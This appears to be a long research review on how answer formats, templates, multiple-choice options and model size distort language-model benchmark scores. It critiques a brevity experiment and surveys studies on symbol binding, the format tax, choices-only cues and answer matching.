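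In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) had enough computing power to measure this noise because they worked with BERT, an early and much smaller language model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two copies of the same size that differed only in the random order of their final training disagreed on about 8% of questions, though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. In a single comparison between two sizes, the larger model did worse on 4.5% of questions, well within that level of disagreement.

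Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 copies of each size and averaged the results for each question. To estimate how many apparent reversals chance would produce, they mixed copies of both sizes into two equal groups and counted how often the groups differed by as much as the two sizes had. After subtracting these, they found that the largest BERT was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of questions. Larger models therefore do worse on some questions, although some of those the team inspected had doubtful or wrong labels. The correlation of −0.39 between size and accuracy in the brevity experiment has no such correction, and the researcher calculated it on the 115 problems already chosen for showing the trend.

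### The models in the large group

The methods section defines small models as those with up to 10 billion parameters and large models as those with at least 70 billion, and it counts 10 small and 11 large models. But the list of 31 models contains 19 small and only 4 large ones. The large group would have to include models down to 14B to reach 11. With 19 small and 4 large models, the earlier example still gives about 18% apparent inverse problems, but their average gap grows from 13 to 21 points, closer to the 28.4 points the researcher reports. The reported gap is uncertain, because the appendix gives group averages of 78.9% and 49.5%, which differ by 29.4 points, but states the difference as 39.9.

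One of the four models in the list with at least 70 billion parameters, Llama-3-70B-Base, is a base model, and it could have a large effect on the group's average. If the other three scored 80% and the base model's answers were all unreadable, the group would average 60%. The group of small models also includes base models, two of them 4B, but each has much less effect on an average of 19 models.

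In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) asked three models to answer 240 arithmetic problems with only the final number. Under greedy decoding, a 7B base model never complied, while an instruction-tuned 3B model always did. The third model, an instruction-tuned Mixtral with 47 billion parameters, complied 58.8% of the time but had the highest accuracy, 30.4% compared with the 3B model's 11.7%. The models also differ in design and numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning or size.

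Two of the four large models that received the brief prompt, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, were below the 70B threshold. The list of 31 has only the base version of DeepSeek-67B, which scored between 8% and 35% on the inverse problems, depending on the benchmark. A third model, Llama-3.1-70B, isn't in the list. But base models can't account for the whole effect, because Llama-3.1-405B is instruction-tuned and its accuracy rose from 41.5% to 67.2%, almost the same gain as the group's.

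### A design that separates length from format

The easiest test is to have a judge re-score the 2,415 responses from the three prompts. If the large models' control accuracy rose from 40.2% to about 66%, the low score would be mainly due to faulty answer extraction. If it stayed near 40%, the responses would actually be wrong or unfinished, and a record of which ones reached the token limit would help distinguish the two.

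The judge must read every response and be able to report that there is no answer. Molfese and colleagues found that their better extraction model recognised only 1.9% of responses in which the reasoning contradicted the conclusion. When they gave the model texts that listed the options without choosing one, it often picked the right option itself. Yang and Hou found another problem with re-scoring only suspected errors. On MATH, the DeepSeek models trailed the Qwen models by 7.9 points under mechanical scoring, but led by 6.9 after a panel of judges reviewed doubtful answers. The panel reviewed 70 answers from DeepSeek and only 24 from Qwen.

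New responses would be needed to vary length and format independently, using four prompts.

| | No format instruction | Must end with "Final answer: X" |
|---|---|---|
| No length limit | Control | Changes format only |
| Under 50 words | Changes length only | Changes both |

If long answers cause the errors, the word limit should help large models in both columns, even when a judge scores the answers. If the problem is readability, the format instruction should help without any word limit, and its benefit should largely disappear when a judge scores the answers. The token limit should be high enough that almost every response finishes. To avoid selection bias, the researcher could choose the inverse problems using half of the models and run the four prompts on the other half.

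Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have already run part of this design on 36 models. The models' average accuracy on GSM8K was 73.6% with no format instruction, 73.6% when they could reason first but had to end with "Final answer:", and 43.1% when they could write only the final answer. On ARC-Easy, the three scores were 84.4%, 84.9% and 84.6%. Banning reasoning therefore greatly reduced accuracy in arithmetic but barely changed it on easy science questions, while the format instruction alone made little difference to either. However, a word limit is milder than a ban, and these averages cover every problem and models from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. A harmful effect of length might not be visible in them if it occurs only in the largest models on a small share of problems.

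## Whether a demanding format costs small or large models more

In the brevity experiment, large models scored badly under a loose prompt that small models handled well. Hu and Frank expected the opposite. They drew on an idea from developmental psychology, that a child may fail a test because of its task demands, which are the parts of the test unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet say the word. If the same holds for language models, a demanding test should lower small models' scores more than large models', so the gap between easy and demanding versions of the same test should shrink as models grow.

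### Four comparisons in 13 base models

Hu and Frank tested this on base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their four tasks compared forced choice with written answers. In one, the model had to continue a pattern in a grid of digits, and the other used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Forced choice offered only the right answer and the tempting one.

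The other two tasks compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model about them. For word prediction, the researchers measured the probability of a passage's real last word, either straight after the passage or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. For grammar, they either checked whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" was more probable than the same sentence ending in "chairs", or listed both sentences and asked the model to answer 1 or 2. Hu and Levy had already found that models do worse when asked such questions, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, but they did not examine the effect of size.

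| Task | Easier measure | More demanding measure | Evidence that the gap changes with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit patterns | Forced choice | Written answer | p = 0.009 |
| Trick questions | Forced choice | Written answer | Not significant |
| Last word | Direct probability | Question about the next word | p = 0.005 |
| Grammar | Direct probability | Question about two sentences | p = 0.046 |

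The gap tended to shrink with size in all four tasks. On the trick questions, larger models did not become more accurate, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. For the Pythia family, the gap changed little with size in three of the tasks. In the grammar task, the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance at every size when asked the question, so their gap could not shrink much. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. On both tasks, the easier measure gave better results earlier in training.

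The two comparisons with written answers are weaker evidence because guessing raises scores under forced choice but mostly not in writing. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers, writes only those correctly, and guesses among four options on the rest. It scores 10% in writing and 32.5% under forced choice, a gap of 1.47 in log odds. A model that knows 80% scores 80% and 85%, a gap of 0.35. The gap shrinks by three quarters even though writing is no harder for the first model than for the second. Guessing can't explain the results for word prediction, which have no options to guess from, or for grammar, where both measures have the same 50% chance level. Those two results are better evidence, though the grammar result is only just significant.

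### Questions and statements in 95 models

In a much larger comparison, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) scored 95 open-weight models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten collections. Every model answered in two ways.

For the first measure, Accuracy on Prompt Execution (APX), the model receives a question with lettered options and an instruction to answer with only the letter of the right one. It generates up to 15 tokens with greedy decoding, and a program searches them for an option's letter or wording. A response that names several options counts as wrong.

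The second measure, Accuracy on Perplexity Score (APS), involves no question at all. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, first turns each option into a statement. For "What color is corn?", it would write "The color of corn is yellow", "The color of corn is blue" and so on. The model under test reads each statement separately, and the statement with the lowest perplexity counts as its answer. For a statement of N tokens,

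perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking among 30 equally likely tokens. Suppose "Corn is yellow" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00003, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.00003, or about 32. If "blue" has a probability of 0.01, "Corn is blue" has a perplexity of about 69, so "yellow" wins.

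APX rose steeply and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. APS rose slowly within a narrow range, and instruction tuning hardly affected it. Small models often did much better at ranking statements than at answering questions, while large models did far better at answering questions.

Bondielli and colleagues call the model size at which APX overtakes APS the prompting break-even point. They plot it without giving a parameter count, and no single count would fit all models and datasets. Instruction-tuned models reach it at a smaller size than base models. Models also reach it at a larger size on SciQ, a set of science questions on which APS is already between 65% and 85%, than on OpenBookQA.

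In a control experiment with 51 of the models, the prompt again showed the question and all the options, but the researchers compared the perplexity of each option instead of letting the model write. This ruled out decoding and extraction errors, yet accuracy rose about as steeply with size as it did with written answers (p = 0.58 for a difference between the slopes). The main reason for the steep rise therefore can't be that small models know the answers but fail to write them down. The result points instead to reading a question with its options and selecting one, which both measures require. The control doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and the two measures correlated only moderately across models, at 0.54.

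The control also complicates Hu and Frank's argument, which treats forced choice as the less demanding format. Choosing between listed options may itself be demanding for a small model.

APS is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Large models score far lower on it than on APX, so it must miss much of what they can do. Under APS, the model cannot compare the options or rule some out. The words that matter also have less effect on the score when the statement is longer. In the three-token example, a tenfold difference in the probability of one word doubled the perplexity, but in a twelve-token statement the same difference would raise perplexity by only about 21%. This may help explain why the two best statements had almost equal perplexity in most models. When the differences are so small, an awkward phrase can decide the ranking, although two language models judged 99% of a sample of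 the statements faithful to the original question and option.

The set of models has minor problems too. Bondielli and colleagues say they left out reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But their list includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode. If they left that mode on, the model would not reach an answer within 15 tokens. A few such models could hardly produce a trend across 95 models, but they could add to the scatter in APX.

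### From the right answer to the right letter

The corn question comes from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), where the options are A for yellow, B for grey, C for blue and D for pink. A model may settle on yellow and still give B a higher probability than A. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson and Wingate (2022) call the step from option to letter "symbol binding" and find that models vary greatly in how well they do it. Experiments cited in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) suggest that the network performs the two steps separately, first working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter.

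Small models have particular trouble with the second step, matching an answer to its letter. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, report that many small models and models without instruction tuning can select the right answer text but not its letter. They trained models on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, and scores improved on all but one of the test sets. This suggests that the models lacked practice with the format more than knowledge of the subjects, although the training could also have taught other skills, such as ruling out unlikely options. Instruction-tuned models can have the same trouble, as shown by the 4B model with reversed margins for arbitrary letters.

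Whether answering by letter is harder depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models both by letter, with the options listed, and by the probability of each option's text, with no options listed. Average accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with text. On HellaSwag, a test of how a short description continues, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text. Exam questions often make sense only beside their options, for example when one is "None of the above". For HellaSwag, a base model has already learned to continue descriptions, and a list of labelled endings interferes with that.

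With four options, 34.4% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A study that used only letters on HellaSwag could therefore find that accuracy rises steeply with model size, largely because of better symbol binding. On MMLU, using only option text could understate the improvement in larger models. *Models Know Models Best* reports averages over all 22 models, so they don't show how either gap changes with size.

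### Explanations without commas

Some formats restrict how a model composes a long answer. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave instruction-tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They repeated each request with eight bans, such as those on commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o then rated the ordinary and restricted responses side by side for comprehensiveness on a scale from 1 to 10.

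Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7% of its rating and Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.9%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues fairly conclude that scale does not help, but the result is weak evidence that larger models lose more, because it rests on one pair of models from different releases. More models would be needed to see a pattern, and losses varied widely among the study's other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 17.4%, OLMo 3 7B lost 37.7% and Qwen2.5 7B lost 48.1%. The effect of the training recipe seems much larger than the 8.8-point difference between the two Llamas.

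It is also unclear from the ratings whether the 70B model wrote worse restricted answers than the 8B model. The 8B model's average rating fell from 8.89 to 6.59. The 70B model's fell by 34.7%, so its restricted answers averaged at most 6.53, slightly below the 8B model's, even if its ordinary answers all received a 10. But the judge always rated a restricted answer next to an ordinary one from the same model, and a better ordinary answer may have made the restricted one look worse. When GPT-4o-mini rated the 8B model's responses one at a time, the bans lowered the ratings by only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it rated them in pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that separate ratings miss real damage, but it could also mean that paired ratings exaggerate the damage.

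Some of the loss in quality is real. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in ordinary responses from three 7B and 8B models and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted responses. Two ordinary responses to the same request would also differ somewhat, so the bans caused only part of this loss. Ten human raters, who did not know which response was which, scored the 8B Llama's restricted responses 27.0% lower for comprehensiveness, close to GPT-4o's figure. Neither check included the 70B model.

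The models can write longer answers under a ban than they do when it applies from the start. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of its usual length when it answered freely first and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the", compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. Mistral went from 52% to 91% and Qwen2.5 from 13% to 59%. The rewrite instruction also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may account for part of the recovery.

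Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe the short answers as a failure of planning. They trained probes to predict response length from hidden states at the end of the prompt, and the probes explained 51% to 94% of the variation. But two thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and bans shortened the responses, so a probe that only detected the ban would have predicted much of the variation, especially in Qwen2.5, where bans shortened responses most. The results are weak evidence of a plan, since we would expect the ban to be detectable in the hidden states anyway.

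Base models lost much less than instruction-tuned ones. Llama 8B and Mistral 7B lost 8% and 11% in their base versions, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 7%. These base models started with ratings of only about 6, so they had less to lose. Instruction tuning therefore seems to produce both the long, well-organized answers and their sensitivity to small restrictions.

### JSON, XML and other templates

Software that passes a model's answer to another program often requires a template such as JSON, which puts each part of the answer in a labelled field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines and measures a "format tax", which is performance in free text minus performance with the template. Ten models answered competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The templates had a field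 for reasoning as well as one for the answer.

Two model families allow a comparison of sizes. The table gives averages over the three tests and four templates. The last column gives results with grammar-constrained decoding, in which the program also blocked every token that would break the template.

| Model | Free-text accuracy | Change with template requested | Change with template enforced |
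|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 points | −8.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 points | −6.7 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 points | −2.3 points |

The larger model lost less accuracy in both families, but only slightly less in Qwen3. The OLMo comparison understates the faults the template caused in the 32B model, because the template also fixed one. In free text, 16% of that model's answers to the logic puzzles were guesses without any reasoning, and the template's reasoning field prevented this.

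Size made a bigger difference in a writing test. When the prompt asked for LaTeX, the quality rating fell by 13.7 points for Qwen3 8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3 32B. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging didn't change these drops much, so the markup itself doesn't fully explain them. The smaller model lost more here, which is the opposite of the Llama result with banned words, although both experiments used a language model to rate long texts.

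Asking for a template caused most of the drop in accuracy, from 61.5% in free text to 57.3%. Enforcing the template lowered accuracy only a little further, to 55.7%, while raising the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Template answers were usually shorter than free-text ones, and models most often switched from right to wrong on questions where the template made the response much shorter or longer. This is consistent with the template disrupting the written reasoning, though hard questions may also produce responses of unusual length.

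The scoring rule also inflated the measured accuracy loss from the format. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program compared answers by fixed rules, but 6.6 points when a language model checked whether the answers were mathematically equivalent. About a third of the apparent loss came from the program marking right answers wrong, such as "10%" where the key had "10".

Separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the remaining loss. In one method, the model answered in free text and then put its answer into the template in a second call. Of 72 combinations of model, test and template, 42 improved significantly over the single call and two got worse. Qwen3 32B had scored 6 to 7 points below free text on the three tests, but with the second call it scored 1 to 2 points above. The first call was the same as in free text, so the extra points probably came from the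 second call correcting some answers or making unclear ones readable. The other method let the model reason in a hidden thinking mode before it filled in the template. It improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse, and it did not repair the damage to writing.

Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a template. Their developers don't publish their sizes, so we can't tell whether scale or training made the difference. GPT-5.4-nano did lose 59.4 points on MATH-500 when the program enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

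### Right answers in broken templates

A low score with a template may mean that the model got the answer wrong or that it failed to follow the template. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, separated the two by deliberately damaging eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added noise to the parameters, removed layers or compressed the models, then tested them on 16 tasks in four formats. CHOOSE is forced choice, ANSWER requires only the answer, JSON requires it in a labelled field, and TWICE requires it twice, separated by a comma.

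Wang and Bagci rescaled each score so that chance is 0 and the intact model's score is 1. They found that the rescaled score falls roughly as exp(−n × h), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format. If damage leaves 90% of the score in CHOOSE, the same damage leaves 0.9^2.5, or 77%, in a format 2.5 times as fragile. The table shows this calculation for their median results under random damage, first with strict scoring and then with credit for any response that contains the right answer.

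| Format | Fragility, strict | Score kept | Fragility, content only | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | 1 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| ANSWER | 1.5 | 85% | 1.45 | 86% |
| JSON | 2.5 | 77% | 1.64 | 84% |
| TWICE | 8 | 43% | 1.93 | 82% |

TWICE loses more than half of its score under strict scoring, but does nearly as well as the bare answer when only the content counts. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in TWICE broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the right answer, so about two thirds of all errors were right answers in the wrong form. The pattern was the same for JSON calls to software functions, where 68.4% of the errors that damage caused were format failures, and 77.4% of those named the right function with the right inputs.

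The content-only scores may be too high, because on some tasks they count the right answer wherever it appears. The evidence for a difference between choosing and writing is also weaker than the table suggests. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for all written answers, CHOOSE was more robust than ANSWER in only five of the eight models, although they had predicted at least seven. They also tested four explanations for why TWICE fails before JSON, even though JSON has more tokens to get exactly right, but none accounted for the result.

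These results show how a weaker model could appear to have lost an ability when it has mostly stopped following the template. They don't measure the effect of size, because a damaged 32B model is not a substitute for an intact 1.5B model. *The Format Tax* limits the risk of mistaking formatting failures for lost ability by counting correct answers even when the template is invalid, so the accuracy losses it reports come mainly from wrong answers.

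### Selecting an answer and composing one

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their conclusions do, because the formats demand different things. A multiple-choice prompt requires a model to select and report one answer, which is scored right or wrong. The case that small models lose more on this format is fairly strong, since Bondielli and colleagues found it across 95 models and Bunn and colleagues found a specific difficulty behind it. A ban on commas requires a model to write a long text in an unfamiliar style, and a judge rates how much the text covers. A short answer can lose a third of its rating even if it is entirely correct. Many of the brief answers that raised large models' accuracy in the brevity experiment would probably rate poorly for comprehensiveness.

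The case that large models lose more accuracy when they compose is much weaker. It depends on the two Llama models, and the Qwen3 models show the opposite for writing in LaTeX. The evidence supports only the claim that a larger model can still lose a lot of accuracy.

Whether following instructions helps a model's score may also depend on the format. A model that doesn't follow a ban on commas loses nothing in comprehensiveness, while one that does may write less. With a strict JSON template, a model that doesn't follow the instruction gets no credit. If larger models follow instructions more reliably, that would raise their scores with the template and lower them with the comma ban. But instruction following doesn't improve steadily with size in every family, as the 8B Qwen3 model's missing answers and the 70B Llama's unmarked ones showed.

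The same results can show a larger loss for small models or for large ones, depending on the unit. For example, a demanding format might lower a small model's accuracy from 30% to 20% and a large model's from 90% to 78%. The large model loses more in percentage points (12 against 10) and in log odds (0.93 against 0.54), but the small model loses a larger share of its score (33% against 13%). Hu and Frank measured the loss in log odds, *The Format Tax* in percentage points, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues as a share of the rating, so their figures can't be compared directly.

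A better test would use one model family at four or more sizes and questions whose full answers are known lists of facts, such as the causes of a disease. Researchers could count the right facts, wrong facts and template errors in each response, with and without the restriction. This would show whether the restriction makes larger models leave out more facts, and whether the rest of their answers become less accurate.

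## When forced choice gives the misleading score

A model may score higher with options than in free text because it knew answers that it failed to write, or because the right answer is among the options. The logic test by Villuri and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. Its prompt contained the same conclusion and the same two answer words under both formats, so forced choice gave the 8B model no extra information. When a question asks for a number or a name, however, the model must produce the answer itself in free text.

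Most experiments on this effect let the model write its reasoning and then choose a letter, instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to each letter. The answer options can help the model under either method, but written reasoning gives it more opportunity to use them.

### How options help

Suppose a question asks which whole number satisfies x³ − 4x = 105 and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. In free text, the model must solve the equation. With options, it can try each number until 5 gives 105. It can also eliminate 4 and 6, because x³ − 4x is even whenever x is even. If it makes a mistake and gets 5.2, it can pick the nearest option and still be marked correct.

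Other cues are in the options themselves, and a choices-only test measures them by showing the model the options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open-weight models this way on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, using worked examples that also left out the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was well above a baseline that always picks the most common letter. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

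They also compared three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Multiple-choice accuracy without the question rose with model size, from 7B to 13B to 70B. These are old models, and the worked examples may have helped them find the cues.

Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. Balepur and colleagues gave models the question with all four options identical or blank, so the models could find the right letter only by remembering it. The models did little or no better than the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, they also did better when they were given the four options together than when they judged each one separately, so they probably compared the options.

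The ability to use cues could make forced-choice accuracy rise while free-form accuracy stays flat. In this invented example, three models know the answers to the same 40% of four-option questions. On the other 60%, the small model guesses, while the larger ones use cues to get more right.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Accuracy on the other 60%, with options | Total accuracy with options | Corrected for guessing |
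|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 35% | 61% | 48% |
| Large | 40% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The correction for guessing doesn't remove the trend, because it assumes that models guess evenly among the options, and larger models use cues to do better than that. Small models' difficulty with option letters would make the trend even steeper. Subtracting the score a model gets from the choices alone doesn't fix the problem either, because the model may ignore the cues when it has the question, or find them mostly on questions it could have answered without them.

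### Guessing the hidden question

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the choices-only test on 12 newer models and examined some of their written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, although the hidden question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

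Models also used less shallow strategies, such as recalling facts, ruling out false statements and trying to guess the question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question and chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Working out a question from its possible answers takes knowledge, but it is a different task from answering in free text, where the model has the question and must supply the answer. The prompt told the models to use any strategy necessary, and their written reasoning may not fully reflect how they chose.

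GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC when it was given only the answer options, without the question. Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was left out. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high helped only slightly when it saw only the options.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on items not used in training. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. After correction for guessing, these scores are about 19% and 34%, so the options in MMLU-Pro reveal more about the answer. One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which may differ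 in style from the original ones. These scores show how much information the options contain, but a model without this training may use less of it.

### Options before, after or never

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested whether the point at which a model sees the answer options affects its score. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks and showed the options before the model reasoned, afterward, or not at all. The models included reasoning models, whose training leads them to write out long reasoning before answering.

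Some gain from options is just luck, so the researchers measured what they call exploitation. It compares accuracy with k options to the accuracy we would expect if the model guessed evenly on every question it missed in free text:

exploitation = accuracy with options − [free-form accuracy + (1 − free-form accuracy)/k]

A model that scores 60% in free text should score 70% with four options. If it actually scores 85%, its exploitation is 15 points.

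Raman and colleagues report that models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, before correcting for guessing. The difference was larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options, so it could gain at most 22.7 points.

Reasoning models also generally had the highest exploitation. Among these models, size did not predict exploitation, and the top three had fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did better in free text had less room to gain from the options. With four options, o3's exploitation couldn't exceed 17 points even if it got every question right.

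The gaps may also be too large because a fixed program graded the free text. It could reject a right answer in unfamiliar wording, much as extraction rules do, and it marked a number wrong if the model gave extra digits that were incorrect. Picking the nearest option explains only part of the gain. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had chosen the option nearest to its free-text answer about 23% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model. The summary of the later conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that a wrong option often misrepresents the model's actual mistake.

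Showing the options after the reasoning gives a better comparison. Raman and colleagues had each model answer in free text, then showed it the options and made it choose a letter immediately. They counted a question as right if either answer was right, which reduced the effect of grading errors. They also subtracted the score each model could get using only the options. All but one of the models they compared still did better when the options came before the reasoning. They used non-reasoning models and Qwen3 models with thinking switched off for the final choice, because other reasoning models would have reasoned again once they saw the options.

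The researchers conclude that multiple choice is a good proxy for free text if a model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. A common alternative is to replace one option with "No other option is correct". In the choices-only test, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But the reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, and they sometimes treated the test as a trick in their written reasoning. The smaller lead may therefore come partly from a new bias.

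### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, which removes the options. The model answers in its own words, and a second language model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Without the reference, the second model would have to solve the question itself, so it could accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

The first test of the method used Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems. A program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions provided the true grades. The table shows each method's agreement with these grades as Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

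| Scoring method | Agreement with true grades |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text after the question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching to a reference | 0.98 |

The model solved about 52% of the problems in free text. When multiple choice disagreed with the true grade, 85% of the time it gave credit for a problem the model had failed in free text. Together with a π of 0.26, these figures imply that the model scored about 76% with options. Guessing on every problem it couldn't solve would have given only 64%.

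Formats with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual problems. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the true 52%, but the model often got different problems right. The first method in the table, which is forced choice in the strict sense, gave results almost unrelated to the model's free-text performance. It also prevented the model from reasoning in writing, so the options aren't the only reason for the low agreement.

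For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate science questions. They kept only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond responses for which both agreed that the question was specific enough and had a single answer. Recent language models given a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But the models and the humans used the same reference answers, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in them. Grading against a reference also doesn't suit questions with many valid answers unless the reference lists them all, and the researchers didn't test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers.

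On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell in the rankings when models had to write answers instead of choosing from options. Several smaller commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only about 60%.

Chandak and colleagues also compared sizes within the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 families. With answer options, 7B and 8B models already seemed close to solving MMLU-Pro and MATH, but in free text even the 32B models scored only around 60%. Multiple choice can therefore also hide improvement with size, because its scores reach their ceiling while free-form scores can still rise.

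### Calculations and news questions

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing an answer with computing it, using 670 atmospheric science problems made from 67 templates. In one format, the model chose from four options. In the other, it wrote a program to compute the answer without seeing the options. In the table, the option scores are corrected for guessing, and computed answers count as correct if they are within 20% of the reference.

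| Model | Choosing an option, corrected | Computing the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 points |

DeepSeek-V4-flash scored higher than GPT-5.5 with answer options but lower without them. The drop in accuracy from removing the options doesn't track overall ability, since it was about the same for GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Qwen2.5 72B.

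Some of the difference between formats came from faulty answer keys. An audit found problems in 19 of the 67 templates. A model can still pick the option that a wrong key marks as correct, but it is unlikely to compute that value. Removing these templates reduced the differences from 20-39 points to 12-27 points. In some responses, the model computed a value far from the reference, noted that it wasn't listed, and chose the nearest option.

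Two other differences between the formats may have contributed. A program had to compute every requested quantity correctly, while one letter could earn credit for a problem with several parts. Writing a working program also takes programming skill. On the researchers' own set of problems, each of the stronger models scored within about three points of its prose score when it wrote a program instead, so programming probably isn't the main cause for them, though it may be for weaker models.

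Offering answer options can raise every chatbot's score without changing how the chatbots rank. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues began testing six chatbots with web search on questions about same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They later compared multiple choice with free text on 850 pairs of responses. Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% in free text, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. With all three graders, the chatbots ranked in the same order as in multiple choice.

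Guessing explains some of the difference. If the chatbots had guessed at random on the questions they missed in free text, their accuracy with options would have been about 77%, which leaves about ten points for other effects of the options. The weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points without options, and Grok 4 lost 13. But a weaker model has more questions to guess on, so guessing would account for about 11 points of GPT-4o mini's loss and 4 of Grok 4's, based on their average multiple-choice scores over the main two-week test. The remaining losses, 11 and 9 points, are similar.

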